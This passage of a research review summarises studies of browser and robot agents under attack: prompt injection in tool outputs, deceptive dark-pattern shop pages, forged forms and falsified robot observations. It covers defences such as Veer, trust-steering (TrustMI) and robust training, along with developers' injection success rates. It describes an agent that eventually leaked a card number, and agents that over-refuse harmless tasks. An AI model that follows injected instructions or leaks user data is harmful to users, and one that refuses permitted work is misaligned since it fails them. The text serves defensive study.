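An agent may appear to resist an attack only because it lacks the skill to carry it out. A robot that can't grip the book will never make the heavy object fall, and a browser agent that can't fill in forms won't type a card number into a fake one. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the AgentBait team) accounted for this in a test of 505 attacks by pairing each attack with a harmless task that needed the same skill. If an attack tried to make the agent download a file, for example, the paired task openly asked it to click the download button.

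They counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could do the paired task. Otherwise they recorded a lack of capability and left the case out:

$$\text{defence rate} = \frac{\text{attacks resisted by a capable agent}}{\text{attacks resisted by a capable agent} + \text{successful attacks}}$$

Excluding capability failures from the defence rate matters most for weaker agents. Agent-E failed for lack of capability in 39% of its cases. Its defence rate was 79.8% without those cases, and counting them as defences would have raised it to about 88%.

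The correction has a small bias. It counts every successful attack but counts a failed attack only if the agent also passes the paired task, so less capable agents may look slightly less secure than they are. Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis with extreme assumptions about the missing cases, and their main conclusions held.

Refusals need a separate score too. An agent should stop and tell the user if a shop is fraudulent, but if an honest shop has added an unwanted warranty, the agent should remove it and finish the purchase. An agent that refuses in both cases causes no harm, but it needlessly fails the user in the second.

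### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the browser. It passes on the user's request, controls how much of the page the model sees, and carries out the model's actions. Wu and colleagues ran seven models in six harnesses and found that the harness mattered about as much as the model. Average defence rates ranged from 57.7% to 79.8% across harnesses and from 58.3% to 77.1% across models.

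The same model could be fairly secure in one harness and easy to exploit in another. GPT-4o resisted 83.8% of attacks in Agent-E and 42.9% in Skyvern 2.0. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model on average, but in Agent-E it resisted only 75.2%, less than GPT-4o. A safety score for a model alone is therefore a poor guide to the security of an agent built with it.

To find out why, the researchers changed one feature at a time, using GPT-4o and 100 attacks from web pages. In Agent-E, one component summarises the situation and another plans the next steps. The planner did not receive the user's original request, so it could mistake an attacker's step for part of the task. Giving it the request raised the share of remaining attacks stopped at the planning stage from 19% to 44%. In Skyvern 1.0, removing a reminder of the user's goal lowered the equivalent figure from 71% to 54%. These results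 support the idea behind SUPERVISOR, which compares each action with what the user asked for.

Agent-E also filters each page before the model reads it, and most of its defences against malicious pages took effect at that stage. But when the researchers let the whole page through, the share of attacks stopped there fell only from 57% to 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may recognise most of these attacks even without the filter.

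One job application shows how a harness can undermine a model's good judgement. The form asked for a credit card number, but the agent's prompt included an instruction throughout not to give out sensitive information. The agent at first refused to fill in the field. It did not notice that the form had gone through, so it kept trying. After several attempts, it dismissed the field as irrelevant, then decided it was necessary and entered the number. Better detection of a completed form might have prevented the leak without any change to the model.

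### Repairing the page before acting

Most defences for browser agents warn the agent or block its actions. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, describe a defence called Veer that repairs the page instead. They designed it for *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Suppose a user asks for a laptop and the shop has quietly added a warranty to the basket. Checking out is the right next step, but it would also buy the warranty. Veer handles this as follows:

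1. It works out from the user's request what the user has authorised. Nothing on a web page can add to this.
2. Before the agent acts, Veer predicts what the action would do, taking into account any settings left over from earlier pages.
3. If the result would include something the user hasn't authorised, Veer identifies what needs to change and what should stay the same. Here the warranty has to go and the laptop has to stay.
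4. It plans all the necessary clicks before making any of them, then checks the page after each one.
5. It returns control to the agent, which checks out.

Yang and colleagues tested Veer on WebDecept, a benchmark that combines 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. They compared it with existing defences, including VIGIL, which reviews actions and sends rejected ones back to the agent, and SafePred, which predicts risks and prompts the agent to replan.

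| Defence | Deception succeeded | Task completed | Task completed without deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| VIGIL | 9.5% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| SafePred | 38.1% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
| Veer | 0.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

VIGIL appears fairly safe, but the agent finished few tasks with it. With SafePred and Veer, the agent completed similar numbers of tasks without deception (122 and 129 out of 315), but the deception succeeded in 120 cases with SafePred and only one with Veer.

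Veer's overall completion rate is lower than SafePred's partly because two of the seven kinds of deception, redirects and price changes, leave no safe way to finish the task. An agent that completes such a task has fallen for the deception, but a plain completion rate counts this failure as a success. Excluding these two kinds, Veer completed 57.3% of tasks safely, compared with 40.0% for the undefended agent.

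The repairs account for much of the benefit. On 88 cases from another benchmark, TrickyArena, the agent completed 85.2% of tasks safely with Veer, but only 50.0% with a version of Veer that blocked harmful actions instead of repairing the page.

However, every case in both benchmarks involves a dark pattern, so the results don't show how often Veer would interfere with an honest shop. A test that included legitimate sites, as ScamWorld does, could measure this. Veer also depends on the page showing the problem and offering a way to undo it, such as removing a warranty from a basket. It can't help when a dishonest seller doesn't send a laptop.

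### Turning a model's trust up and down

*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fall for attacks because they are too trusting. The study changed how trusting six open models were by adjusting their internal activations.

They began with 2,000 short conversations, each with two possible replies. In one conversation, a user wants to overwrite a shared copy of some code and claims to have told the other volunteers to delete their own copies. The trusting reply gives a command that overwrites the shared copy, while the distrustful reply gives a version that stops if anyone else has added work. Both replies help the user, so they differ in how much they trust the user's claim, not in whether they refuse.

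The researchers then learned a direction for each layer of the model that makes one kind of reply more likely than the other. While the model runs, they add this direction to its activations:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Here h is the set of activations at layer ℓ, v is the learned direction and α is the strength of the change. A positive α makes the model more trusting and a negative α makes it less trusting, without changing the model's weights.

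The tests covered three agent benchmarks, two of which also include harmless tasks for comparison. In AgentDojo, the user's task is harmless, but a tool returns text containing a prompt injection. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, and a matched set of harmless requests measures usefulness. The table shows results for five of the models, before trust was changed and with trust at its lowest setting, α = −2.

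| Model | Injections that succeeded | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33.6% → 7.1% | 29.5% → 26.9% | 74.8% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% → 1.1% | 24.6% → 16.3% | 68.6% → 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.0% → 1.6% | 25.5% → 11.2% | 44.8% → 35.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.4% → 2.2% | 15.9% → 7.1% | 41.7% → 23.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.9% → 0.1% | 8.4% → 1.7% | 30.3% → 7.2% |

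Qwen3.5-27B became much harder to attack through its tools and lost little of its usefulness. Olmo-3-7B's score fell by about three-quarters on harmless requests and about four-fifths on harmful ones, so it was mostly doing less on both kinds of request.

The two models also differed in how their refusal rates changed. Llama-3.1-70B's refusals rose from 45% to 70% of harmful requests and from 1% to 13% of harmless ones. Olmo-3-7B refused about 11% of harmless requests before and after the change, and slightly fewer harmful ones afterward. Its scores fell because it accomplished less on the requests it didn't refuse. A harm score alone wouldn't distinguish this from an increase in refusals.

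A smaller reduction in trust can do less harm to performance on ordinary tasks. At α = −1, injections against Olmo-3.1-32B succeeded 7.3% of the time, down from 11.4%, and the model completed 32.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the same as before. At α = −2, it completed 21.5%.

The protection depended on lowering trust in the right source. When Lasnier and colleagues changed only how the models processed the user's messages, injections from tools succeeded at least as often as before. On Qwen3.5-9B the rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%, perhaps because a model that trusts its user less relies more on its tools. A developer could therefore set trust high for a verified user and low for web pages. But low trust in web pages applies equally to true and false claims, whereas under the corroboration requirement for safety warnings, the agent's response at least depends on how much support a claim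 has.

Some of the injections resemble false prerequisites. They are written as if they came from the user, with a request to do something "first", before the original task. But they are still commands, so these results don't show whether lower trust would protect an agent from a forged form that contains no commands.

### Training a policy to resist falsified observations

All the defences that have worked so far check or adjust a model from outside. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026) build resistance into the policy itself. They defend against an attacker who falsifies what a trained agent observes to make it behave in a chosen way, such as opening a window it has learned to close.

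The defender doesn't know which behaviour the attacker wants. Training therefore discourages the policy from changing its actions much when its observations change slightly. The policy maximises

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \lambda \,\max_{\nu} \sum_t \gamma^t D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

In this formula, π gives the policy's choices when it sees the true state s, and π∘ν gives its choices when an attacker ν falsifies what it sees. D measures how different the two sets of choices are and is zero if they are the same. λ sets how much keeping D small matters compared with reward.

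The factor γ^t makes the penalty strongest at the start of a run, which is why the method is called *time-discounted* regularisation. With γ at 0.9, a change at step 20 counts 12% as much as one at the start. This leaves the policy freer to react later in the task.

The method rests on a theorem that limits the attacker's extra gain. If D is never more than κ, the theorem implies

$$\text{extra gain} \le \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\bar{R}}{1-\gamma}$$

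where R̄ is the most the attacker can gain in one step. With γ at 0.9 and κ at 0.01, the extra gain is at most 1.41R̄, while an attacker in full control could collect up to 10R̄ over the whole run. Halving the limit requires cutting κ to a quarter. The limit holds for any behaviour the attacker might want, so the defender doesn't have to guess.

Yamabe and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. When the attacker wanted the arm to close a window, the best attack scored 4,505 against an undefended policy, almost as much as a policy trained to close the window. The best attack scored 482 against the time-discounted policy. Applying the same penalty equally at every step gave similar protection, but the time-discounted policies did 28.2% better on their own tasks on average.

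The method failed completely in one case, where the attacker wanted a drawer closed. The best attack scored 4,860, slightly more than with no defence. The equal penalty cut this to 4, but that policy did only about half as well on its own task as the time-discounted one.

The protection also assumes that the attacker can change each measurement only slightly and can't change the world itself. The method therefore doesn't cover a person who crouches in front of a tracking drone, or a thief who gives a robot real points. The theorem also discounts the attacker's later gains, so it offers less protection against someone who wants one harmful act at the end of a long run. An attack that makes an arm open the window it was trained to close effectively replaces the arm's objective, much like the enchanting attack. Extending this steadiness to large changes in evidence would bring back the problem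 with defining robustness as unchanged behaviour, because an agent has to respond when the evidence is true.

### What developers report

Developers' own figures for browser agents mostly concern prompt injection, and Anthropic's have improved a lot. In early tests of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, 23.6% of 123 attacks succeeded without mitigations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic later reported a rate of about 1% with a newer model and better safeguards. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, this is still a meaningful risk.

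The 1% comes from a harder test than the 23.6%, one in which Anthropic used an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate test that allowed 15 attempts. In that test, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rates for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

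Repeated attempts can still defeat safeguards, at least on older models. In the tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. If every attempt without safeguards had the same independent 17.8% chance of success as the first, about 25 attempts would have made success nearly certain. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200, which suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. An average rate therefore doesn't show where an agent is weak.

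OpenAI and Google describe the problem as ongoing. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS reports that Google has announced automated systems that detect and respond to threats in real time.

Low success rates for injection don't necessarily mean low rates for deception. Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial agents, and both were more vulnerable to deceptive page designs than to injection. Against Claude Computer Use with Claude Haiku 4.5, injections succeeded 16.7% of the time and deceptive designs 22.1%. Against Gemini Computer Use with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates were 14.3% and 25.5%. These models are smaller than the ones in Anthropic's best results, so their rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

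### Attacks the defence hasn't seen

A defence that has only learned to recognise its training examples will fail against a new trick. Liu and colleagues tested this most directly. Their guard did almost as well on new versions of the hazards it had trained on, with harm in 6% to 11% of trap scenes. They then had GPT-5 invent hazards without seeing the benchmark, and kept two. In one, opening a drawer makes an object fall out of a gap. In the other, pushing a door knocks something over.

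The researchers finalized the guard before testing it on two hazards, a door and a drawer, with 60 trials each. With the guard, harm fell from 84.2% to 24.2% of the 120 trials, while task completion in safe scenes fell from 63.3% to 55.8%. The drawer is the better test because the door resembles a hazard from the training set, in which a microwave door hits a nearby object. The results combine the two hazards, but the totals show that the guard reduced harm from the drawer. Without the guard, 101 trials ended in harm. At most 60 of those involved the door, so at least 41 involved the drawer. With the guard, only 29 trials ended in harm across both hazards.

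This is good evidence that the guard can recognise new physical hazards, though both still involve a robot knocking something over. TrustMI's directions carried over further, from everyday conversations to injections in tool outputs. Adversarial training carried over poorly in the robot-arm tests, where policies trained against attacks meant to lower their reward were still easy to steer towards another behaviour in most tasks. In the window-closing test, the best attack on one of these policies still scored 4,270.

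None of these experiments trained an agent against one way of exploiting its objective and then tested it against a very different one. Researchers could, for instance, train a browser agent to reject false prerequisites, then test whether it also resists invented hazards better. They would need ordinary and harmless versions of each kind of attack, because an agent that had merely become more suspicious would also resist both kinds.

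Most of the attacks in these tests, including the trap scenes, the deceptive pages and the AgentDojo injections, also stayed the same whatever the defence did. Anthropic's automated attacker and the ones that Yamabe and colleagues trained are exceptions, since they could try many approaches against their target. An attacker who can study a defence may find harmful cases that the defence treats as harmless. A stricter test would therefore give attackers details of the defence and let them revise their attacks. It would also repeat the ordinary tasks after each change to the defence, to check whether the agent had begun to refuse legitimate requests.
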